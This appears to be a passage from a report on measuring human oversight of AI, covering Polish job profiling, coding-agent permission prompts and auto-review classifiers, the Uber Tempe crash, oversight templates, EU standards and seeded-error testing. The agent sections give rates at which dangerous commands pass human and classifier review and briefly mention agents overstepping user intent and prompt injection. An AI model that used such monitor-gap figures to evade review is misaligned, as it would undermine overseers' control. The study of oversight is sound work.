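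In Poland the error rate was hard to estimate even in principle. Suppose the software put a woman in the third profile who would have found work after a training course. She doesn't get the course, remains unemployed, and the records appear to confirm the profile. Because the profile determined what help people got, the records couldn't show how they would have done with help they weren't offered. The same problem applies to the calls that screeners in Allegheny County decided not to investigate, and to the haulage company's rejected applicants. An employment office could get around this by offering the full range of help to a random sample of people, whatever their profile, and tracking how they do.

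Override logs can also miss real interventions. A clerk who thought the software would put somebody in the wrong profile could have recorded one of the answers differently. The software would then produce the profile the clerk wanted, and the log would show agreement. If a manager sets a target for overrides, the log can instead overstate real intervention, because clerks can meet the target by changing profiles where little is at stake.

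Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected to how the government had regulated the data used in it. For most of the time the profiling was in use, the labour offices had records of how often clerks disagreed with the software, but these did not show whether the disagreement helped anyone.

### How developers supervise AI agents

Software developers now approve or interrupt AI agents on a much larger scale than the Polish records cover. Most of the evidence on this comes from the companies that sell the agents. They have data that nobody else has, but also a commercial interest in showing that agents can work with less supervision.

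Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, which are among the best-known agents, write software and run commands on the user's computer. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each such action, which made the user a human in the loop. Users could also switch to automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they saw a problem, which made them humans on the loop.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how users' oversight of an agent changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, that share rises to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets these changes as a shift from checking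 every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the data are also compatible with less reassuring explanations. People who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The interruption rate also counts interruptions made for any reason, and many have little to do with avoiding harm. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue on their own.

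Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Six months later, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. The rise could mean that users became more careless, that the agent proposed fewer bad actions, or that the prompts covered different actions. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that allow certain commands without a prompt, so the remaining prompts aren't a random sample of the agent's actions.

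| Self-reported measure | Figure | What could explain it besides the quality of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% | Most of the commands are harmless |
| Plans that users reject | 39% | Users may realise that they want something else |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for experienced ones | Less trusting users may have left |
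| Turns that users interrupt | 5%, rising to about 9% | Experienced users may set harder tasks |

The formula for override rates applies here too, with a rejection rate of 3%. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, users who reject 3% are mostly rejecting harmless commands, and a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. We should expect a high approval rate when a careful user works with a good agent, but we would also see one if the user clicked "yes" without reading.

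Anthropic used a seeded error to distinguish between these possibilities. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command, which gives a hit rate that can't be obtained from an approval rate.

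The test doesn't give a false alarm rate. If we take the 3% rejection rate from ordinary use instead, $d'$ is about 0.8, similar to the recruiters in the hiring experiments. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different groups of people. At that sensitivity, a developer who wanted to catch half of all dangerous commands would also have to reject about 22% of the harmless ones. A developer who gets a hundred prompts a day would stop the agent over harmless commands more than twenty times. "Review every command" is therefore probably an infeasible objective for most developers, however clearly a company states it.

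The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains much of this drop. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment for the swap at random, so testers who went through many prompts may have differed from the others in how quickly they clicked.

Anthropic used these results to justify *auto mode*, in which a classifier (software that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Humans caught 6 of the 116 it let through. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. An employer who adds a human check behind such a classifier should give that person a task other than rereading the same prompts.

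The testers had no code of their own to lose, so these numbers may not apply to developers working on real projects. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

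Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If auto mode led to more flags for harmless sessions, its share of harmful ones would fall even if the number of harmful actions stayed the same.

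OpenAI separates the two purposes of measurement more clearly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its *sandbox*, the restricted area where it can work freely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went to this reviewer, which denied 7, and only 3 ended with a question to the user. Trębacz and colleagues list the reviewer's 99.1% approval rate under usability and measure safety separately with artificial dangerous cases. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of the cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, for example by unintentionally transferring data or weakening security settings.

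These are good measures of the software, but they don't cover what the human should achieve. OpenAI runs Codex on the principle that low-risk actions should proceed freely and higher-risk ones should stop for review. This specifies an action and a broad class of risk, but not how many bad actions the review should stop. The person who gets 3 questions in 10,000 actions also now sees only the harder cases, and may have lost track of what the agent is doing. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, which makes it even harder to keep track.

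Independent researchers have begun to study the people whose behavior these numbers measure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a permission prompt doesn't ensure that users understand the request or assess its consequences. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it read its approval requests less closely. If so, a low rejection rate could mean that they are paying attention to the output instead of the requests. It would then be a mistake to judge these developers' oversight by their approvals, or other developers' oversight by their interruptions.

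An approval rate is a good measure of how often a system makes people stop the agent, and of how that changes after an update. The company controls much of this. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That increase did not require any change in people's judgment. To check whether its oversight works, a software team could plant a few harmless but dangerous-looking commands each month, count how many its developers stop, and record the damage that real commands cause. It could also set limits before the agent starts, as Baum and colleagues propose, and log how often the agent reaches them.

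### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't assign legal liability, published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

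Uber had asked the operator to watch the road and the system, and to take control whenever the car couldn't handle a situation. The company had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. When it recognised that a collision was imminent, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily, and expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

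UN Regulation 157 lets a driver look away from the road and normally gives them ten seconds to take over. Uber's operator had to notice the danger without help and respond within seconds, after long periods when nothing happened. Uber had set its own objective for the operator, which amounted to preventing every collision that the software didn't. Arizona didn't require the company to show that an operator could meet it.

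The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked back at the road about a second before the crash. Uber's rules banned phones. A camera recorded the operator's face, and managers could have watched the recordings, but the NTSB found that they rarely did. About five months earlier, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. The remaining operator had more to do and no colleague in the next seat who would have noticed the phone.

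The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's impairment and crossing outside a crosswalk. The legal consequences fell more heavily on the operator. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber in 2019, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This fits Li and colleagues' warning about people who absorb a disproportionate share of the blame, though the operator had also clearly broken a rule that anyone could have followed.

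An investigation like this can establish causes, which a log cannot do. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from video and vehicle data and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A record of interventions would have been almost useless here, because until the last moment it would have shown a car that needed little help. A manager could have taken that as a sign that both the software and the operator were doing well.

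The NTSB investigated this trip only because somebody died, so its report can't show how common the problem was. Other operators may have watched the road and prevented many collisions, or most of them may have been distracted without consequences. Uber could have found out by reviewing its own camera recordings from a random sample of trips and measuring how long operators looked away. An objective such as "operators look away from the road for no more than two seconds at a time" would have given managers a reason to watch the recordings before the crash.

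The NTSB also couldn't measure how much difference a second operator would have made, although it reasonably concluded that removing the second operator had reduced safety. To measure this, Uber would have had to assign one or two operators to its cars at random. Deaths would have been too rare to use as the measure, since there is only about one for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Uber could instead have staged hazards on a closed track after an hour of uneventful driving and counted how many the operators reacted to in time.

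## Written specifications, standards and compliance tests

Uber never had to show that its operator could do what the company expected. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Gaube and colleagues developed a written template that could expose this kind of gap. Developers, deployers, auditors and regulators can fill it in for an AI system in any field.

### How the template works

The template separates the *task layer*, the work that the AI system does or supports, from the *oversight layer*, the work of watching it. In the task layer, users describe the goals and risks of the task, the system's known failure modes, the people who work with it and the rules they follow. In the oversight layer, they describe the overseers, the tools that support them, the organisation around them and the oversight task itself. The oversight task has four entries:

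- Purpose: why the system needs oversight, such as to keep people safe.
- Goals: what overseers should specifically achieve, such as detecting anomalies.
- Outcomes: measurable results of oversight, such as a lower error rate.
- Risks: how oversight could itself go wrong, for instance because nobody knows whom to alert.

A complete oversight objective needs both goals and measurable outcomes, because goals can specify the risk and the action, but only a measurable outcome can specify the level.

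Users then describe oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor signals from the system, assess the risk against their goals, decide whether to act, intervene if needed, and monitor the effects. At the decision step, users record whether overseers follow predefined rules or their own judgment. Users describe a separate loop for each level of oversight that applies (real-time, systemic or compliance).

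One person can work in both layers. A radiologist who reads a scan with the tool's help is working in the task layer, but also oversees the tool when they override its output or report a recurring fault. An organisation that shares Baum and Laux's concern about combining these roles can use the template to assign them to different people.

Gaube and colleagues tell users to treat the entries as examples and to add or omit them as needed. A hospital and a control tower can therefore use the same template, but an organisation can also leave out the outcomes, the entry most likely to show whether its oversight works.

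### The objectives in four cases

Small teams with expertise in each field completed the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT scans. Their real-time objectives differ considerably:

| Case | Real-time overseer | Goal | Measurable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A hiring manager | Assess whether the AI's evaluation is adequate for each applicant | None for oversight |
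| Air traffic control | Controllers and their supervisors | Keep aircraft safe by correcting wrong predictions and advice | Number and severity of safety incidents, then late arrivals |
| Insulin delivery | The patient, sometimes a parent or school nurse | Respond at once when blood sugar leaves the safe range | Emergencies avoided, time in the target range |
| Head CT scans | The reporting radiologist | Identify wrong or incomplete outputs, and keep the AI's output aligned with clinical judgment | Safe decisions, corrected errors and timely escalation, without a unit |

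Air traffic controllers have the clearest priorities. Safety comes before smooth traffic and regulatory compliance, so a controller who delays an aircraft because a predicted flight path looks wrong knows which goal takes precedence. But serious incidents are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that controllers are catching the AI system's errors. Air traffic organisations partly make up for this by also logging AI errors that didn't lead to an incident. They often run a changed system in simulation for several weeks without an incident before using it with real aircraft.

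With insulin delivery, the overseer is usually also the person at risk. An algorithm adjusts the pump's background dose, often while the patient sleeps, and the patient can override a suggested dose or switch the automation off. A patient who doubts the glucose sensor can check it with a finger-prick blood test. This gives a ground truth within minutes, which an employer almost never has, so it would be fairly easy to count how often patients notice that the sensor is wrong. The completed template doesn't include that count, a target for time in range, or a compliance level.

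The radiologist's second goal, keeping the tool's output aligned with clinical judgment, is a poor one. A radiologist can meet it perfectly by accepting everything the tool suggests, but automation bias produces the same agreement. It would be better to compare both the tool's output and the radiologist's judgment with the patient's eventual diagnosis.

None of the four teams specified how good a result has to be.

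### The hiring case as published

The hiring case concerns the interview-scoring system from the first section. Poor transcripts can lower the scores of applicants whose first language isn't English. The developers trained the system's evaluation module on 1,000 earlier applicants to score each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%.

The oversight task has three goals. A hiring manager is to assess whether the evaluation is adequate for each applicant, a technician whether the module works properly at the group level, and compliance officers whether the module discriminates. Because each goal is only to "assess" something, an overseer could meet it by forming an opinion, even if that opinion is wrong.

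The manager monitors audio quality, accents and a warning tool that estimates transcription errors. The technician monitors performance benchmarks and shifts in scores between groups, and the compliance officers judge whether reported problems are fairness issues. They mainly assess the risk that the transcripts are worse for some applicants than for others. At the decision step, they all act according to their training, duties and discretion. The manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently, and the technician and compliance officers can stop the module.

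Discretion is useful for problems that nobody expected, but here the team knew the main risk in advance and could have set an error rate at which the manager must act. Without that threshold, the manager's other duties will probably influence the decision. The manager has to fill vacancies quickly, and assessing an applicant independently takes longer than accepting a score.

Gaube and colleagues report that completing the template revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The published version still has this risk, because it allows the technician and the compliance officers to stop the module but doesn't require any of them to.

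The manager's intervention also needs rethinking. If the manager ignores the score whenever an accent has caused transcription errors, the manager alone assesses those applicants, while everyone else gets a score. Any bias the manager has against their accents then affects the people whom oversight should protect. If somebody corrected the transcript and ran the software again, all applicants would go through the same procedure.

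### The hiring case completed

Suppose an employer receives 12,000 recorded interviews a year, and eight managers review 1,500 each, starting on 1 March 2027. A transcript counts as seriously wrong if correcting it changes the applicant's score by at least 10 points. This definition provides a ground truth without anyone having to decide who the best applicant is. In this example, about 4% of transcripts are seriously wrong. The numbers and dates here and in the table are illustrations, not recommendations.

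| | Individual applicants | The module as a whole | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A wrong transcript costs a suitable applicant an invitation | A fault distorts many scores before anyone notices | Transcription errors cost applicants whose first language isn't English more points than others |
| Overseer and action | The manager requests a corrected transcript and a new score | The technician stops the module | A named compliance officer stops the module until the vendor fixes it |
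| Measure | Share of seriously wrong transcripts the manager catches, and share of good ones they reject | Time from a bad weekly sample to the stop | Average points lost to transcription errors, compared between the two groups |
| Threshold | Catch at least 80%, reject at most 20% of good ones | One working day after a sample with 6 or more seriously wrong transcripts | A gap of at most 2 points |
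| Sample | 40 seeded errors per manager per year, and 80 good transcripts from the weekly sample | 60 random interviews a week | 200 interviews per group each quarter, from the weekly samples |
| First review date | 29 February 2028 | 31 August 2027 | 31 May 2027 |
| Response to failure | A second person reviews the manager's cases until the manager passes a retest | Make the stop automatic and recheck the scores produced in the meantime | Correct the transcripts of applicants rejected that quarter, rescore them and invite those who now qualify |

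The manager passes by catching at least 37 of the 40 seeded errors and rejecting at most 9 of the 80 good transcripts. A manager whose true rate is only just at one of the thresholds would pass that part of the test about 3% of the time, so a pass is strong evidence that the manager meets the thresholds. A fail is weaker evidence, because a manager who really catches 95% of errors would still fail the first part about 14% of the time, and one who catches 90% would fail it about 58% of the time. The employer therefore responds to a fail with a second reviewer and a retest, not dismissal. The employer can respond as soon as a manager misses a fourth seeded error, without waiting for the review date.

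These thresholds may be too ambitious. Together they require a $d'$ of about 1.7, and the recruiters in the hiring experiments had between 0.7 and 1.1. The managers have an advantage because they can listen to the recording, but the employer should run a pilot before committing to the figures. With a $d'$ of 1, a manager would have to reject about 44% of the good transcripts to catch 80% of the wrong ones. If the pilot produced a result like that, it might be simpler to have someone correct the transcript of every applicant who narrowly missed an invitation.

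The technician's weekly sample would cause one or two false alarms a year. If a fault raised the share of seriously wrong transcripts from 4% to 20%, the first sample taken after the fault would reveal it about 99% of the time. The technician would then have to stop the module, so it would be clear who should act.

If the transcription corrections change individual scores by amounts with a standard deviation of 8 points, samples of 200 applicants per group measure the gap to within about 1.6 points. The measure of discrimination covers only the points that applicants lose through bad transcription, so it wouldn't reveal any bias that the evaluation module learned from its 1,000 earlier applicants. To look for that bias, the compliance officer could also compare the groups' invitation rates and investigate large differences. The employer would need a lawful way to record applicants' first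 language for either comparison.

The specification only prevents managers from ignoring the problem everyone already knew about. They can still set a score aside for a reason nobody foresaw, as long as they record it.

### What official guidance and draft standards add

Employers writing such a specification will find plenty of official advice on measures but little on results. AESIA's non-binding guide to Article 14 (2025), last revised on 10 December 2025, uses an insulin pump and a system that awards aid to families as examples. AESIA planned to update the guide once legislators had approved the Omnibus, which they did in 2026, so a newer version may exist.

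For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. In its insulin example, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient takes it. A doctor could not do this for the pumps in Gaube and colleagues' case. If a pump adjusted the dose every five minutes, a doctor would have to approve 288 adjustments per patient per day, including at night. The safety of patients using these pumps depends on automatic adjustment, alarms and the option to switch the automation off, and clinicians review the settings about once a quarter.

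AESIA lists 32 items of documentation for providers and deployers, including manuals, risk management requirements and governance procedures, but none is a record of how many errors the overseers caught. AESIA recommends assessing staff after training and testing them with deliberate errors, but sets no pass mark for either.

European standards could matter more, because under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, prEN 18229-1. AESIA's guide and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article by a German technology association, both refer to that plan. By May 2026, the draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered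 only logging.

Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August 2026 as Part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Public comments in Germany are due by 7 October 2026, so the text may still change. Providers therefore can't yet rely on it for the presumption of conformity.

The draft's table of contents suggests a more demanding approach than a list of capabilities. It includes clauses on the following:

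- oversight objectives and the identification of risk scenarios
- the time available to react, and cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible
- overload, and reviews of who has been assigned to oversight
- limits on residual risk when deployers carry out the oversight measures
- testing for automation bias, separately from awareness of it

Some of these clauses address problems discussed earlier. A clause on reaction time could prevent a developer from giving an operator a task as hopeless as braking in 1.2 seconds. Limits on residual risk could stop the vendor of the CV-ranking software from leaving most of the risk to a recruiter who has 72 seconds per CV. Laux and Ruschemeier doubted that standards bodies would require every high-risk system to be tested for automation bias, but given the clause on testing, they may have been too pessimistic.

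However, a clause's heading doesn't show how strict the clause is. "Testing for automation bias" could require a provider to measure how many errors people catch, or only to record that it ran some test. That clause and the one on objectives each take up less than a page. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, on the website of the British standards body BSI, the draft covers every sector and is aimed mainly at organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. A standard that broad could hardly set one catch rate, but it could require each provider to choose one and justify it.

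The international draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), offers guidance on human control and monitoring to all types of organisation. It extends an earlier document on keeping AI systems controllable. According to its entry in the DIN catalogue, the German comment period ended on 16 February 2026. Because the document is guidance, an employer could use any outcome criteria in the final version but wouldn't have to meet them.

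### Checklists and empirical tests

Until a standard specifies how to test compliance, auditors have to decide for themselves. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe options ranging from simple checklists to empirical studies of the overseers. They note that the problem also arises outside the EU, since Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement.

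Checklists are cheap, and auditors already know how to use them, but it is hard to know when one is complete. An auditor who starts with "the overseer has received adequate training" could keep adding items indefinitely, such as the overseer's skills, the length of a shift and the number of breaks.

In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by testing which type of explanation helps overseers most. These tests provide direct evidence, but somebody with experience in human-computer interaction or psychology has to plan and interpret them. The results may not apply to other workplaces, and one study often can't settle a design question.

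A catalogue of audit methods shows the imbalance between these approaches. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's obligations down into activities that an auditor can carry out. It classifies each activity as a *control*, which covers processes, documentation and safeguards, or a *test*, which measures how something behaves under specified conditions. Five of the seven methods for technical robustness are tests, while all seven for human agency and oversight are controls.

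Three of those seven concern the people who use a system, such as whether they consented or can opt out. The other four concern oversight. Each could have a test beside it, as these invented examples for the interview-scoring system illustrate:

| Control | What the auditor confirms | A test to go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual override | A person can take control at any time | Share of seeded errors that managers override |
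| Supervisory control | People can supervise the system and intervene when necessary | Time from a planted fault to the technician's stop |
| Strategic governance | The organisation has defined and documented its oversight | Whether the people named in the document respond to an unannounced alarm |
| Audit trails | Tamper-evident logs record the system's actions | Whether an auditor can trace a known fault in the logs |

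Buscemi and colleagues already include a similar idea, *chaos engineering*, among their tests for robustness. Engineers introduce faults into a realistic environment to find out whether the system recovers. An auditor could do the same to find out whether the overseers notice the faults. Buscemi and colleagues regard controls and tests as complementary and don't claim that their list is exhaustive, so adding tests of overseers would fit their approach.

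Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by using an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give sufficiently clear results. But oversight that doesn't work can still clearly pass a checklist, and then an auditor would have no reason to test it. It would be safer to choose the method based on potential harm. An auditor could require a test wherever an undetected error might deprive someone of a job or income or damage their health, and accept a checklist elsewhere.

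#### What testing costs

For the employer with 12,000 interviews, the weekly sample accounts for most of the work. If correcting a transcript takes ten minutes, 60 a week add up to 520 hours a year. The seeded errors take another 32 hours, at six minutes for each of the 320 interviews. Together that is 552 hours, almost half of the 1,200 hours the managers spend reviewing real applicants. It would be useful to work this out before buying the software, because an employer that wants it to save time might decide that it isn't worth having on these terms.

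Testing takes more time if the employer has to repeat it. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to retest, but mention software updates and staff changes as possible triggers. If the vendor updates the software every month, repeating the full set of seeded errors would take 384 hours of the managers' time a year. It would also distort the result, because the seeded interviews would make up about a quarter of everything the managers saw.

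The employer can instead keep a few hundred recordings with corrected transcripts and run each new version of the software on them, which takes none of the managers' time. If the new version makes about as many serious errors as before, and of the same kinds, last year's result for the managers probably still holds. If it makes different errors, such as leaving out the word "not", the employer needs to find out whether the managers notice those too. A new manager should take the test in any case.

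Testing is harder for small firms, because they need as many errors for a convincing test as large firms do. Suppose a company interviews 100 applicants a year and one manager reviews the transcripts in ten hours. A test with 40 seeded errors and 80 good transcripts would take twelve hours, longer than the real reviews. Only about four of the 100 real transcripts would be seriously wrong, which is far too few for a convincing test.

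It makes more sense for the vendor to run one large test with recruiters from many small firms and publish the catch rate, the false alarm rate and the working conditions. The small company could then adopt the same working conditions and give its manager ten seeded errors as a basic check. Ten errors are too few to demonstrate a catch rate of 80%, but a manager who missed seven of them would need help. This arrangement would also reduce the legal uncertainty that Langer, Lazar and Baum expect to deter small businesses from using AI.

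### Seeded errors in practice

AESIA calls its version of seeded errors a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately generates some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to check whether staff rely on the system too much. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and enter the right dose. In the other example, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't match a family's income and needs.

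AESIA restricts this mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. But people who know they are in a test may look more carefully than usual, so results from training sessions will probably overstate how many errors they catch in routine work.

Airport security offers a precedent for testing during real work. With *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine adds a fictional weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. Once the screener has responded or let the bag pass, the machine reveals that the weapon was fictional. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could never measure a screener's hit rate from them. If the machine added a fictional weapon to one in every 200 bags, a screener who checked 600 bags a shift would see 40 of them in about 13 shifts. The screener also gets regular practice at finding something that might otherwise never appear.

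Screeners look for weapons, but the same method can test whether people catch an AI system's errors, if the organisation can reveal each seeded error before it affects anyone. The employer with recorded interviews could hire actors to record interviews with poor audio, place them in the managers' queue and remove them before anyone sends an invitation. A hospital could insert old scans that its tool had misread, provided that no report reached a real patient's file and no emergency patient had to wait longer. For an air traffic controller or a patient with an insulin pump, there may be no safe moment to reveal the error, so it is better to use a simulator.

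Seeded errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. A family whose aid obviously doesn't match its income is easy to spot, and an actor with a crackling microphone may sound different from a nervous applicant in a noisy flat. The employer can check this with its weekly samples, which would contain about 125 real errors over a year. If the eight managers together caught 90% of the seeded errors but only half of the real ones, the employer would know the seeded errors were too easy.

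Testing the managers also changes their work. Forty seeded errors a year would raise the share of seriously wrong transcripts that a manager sees from 4% to about 6.5%. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, so the test may overstate the managers' usual hit rate, though probably only slightly here. For a system that made one error in 10,000 outputs, even a few seeded errors would make up nearly all the errors the overseer saw, and the measured hit rate could be far too high.

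Managers who know about the seeded interviews may start looking for actors instead of errors. If their bonus depends on the result, they also have a reason to reject any transcript that looks slightly odd, so the employer has to count false alarms too. The employer can reduce this pressure by scoring the team instead of each manager. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each coding session, which produced a good estimate for the whole group but almost no information about any one tester. Similarly, five seeded errors for each of the eight managers would give the employer 40 in total, enough to judge the oversight arrangement as a whole.

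The method can only cover errors that somebody has thought of. An employer that seeds bad transcripts will not learn whether its managers would notice that the evaluation module gives lower scores to applicants who pause before answering. To find problems like that, someone has to read a random sample of interviews without being told what to look for.
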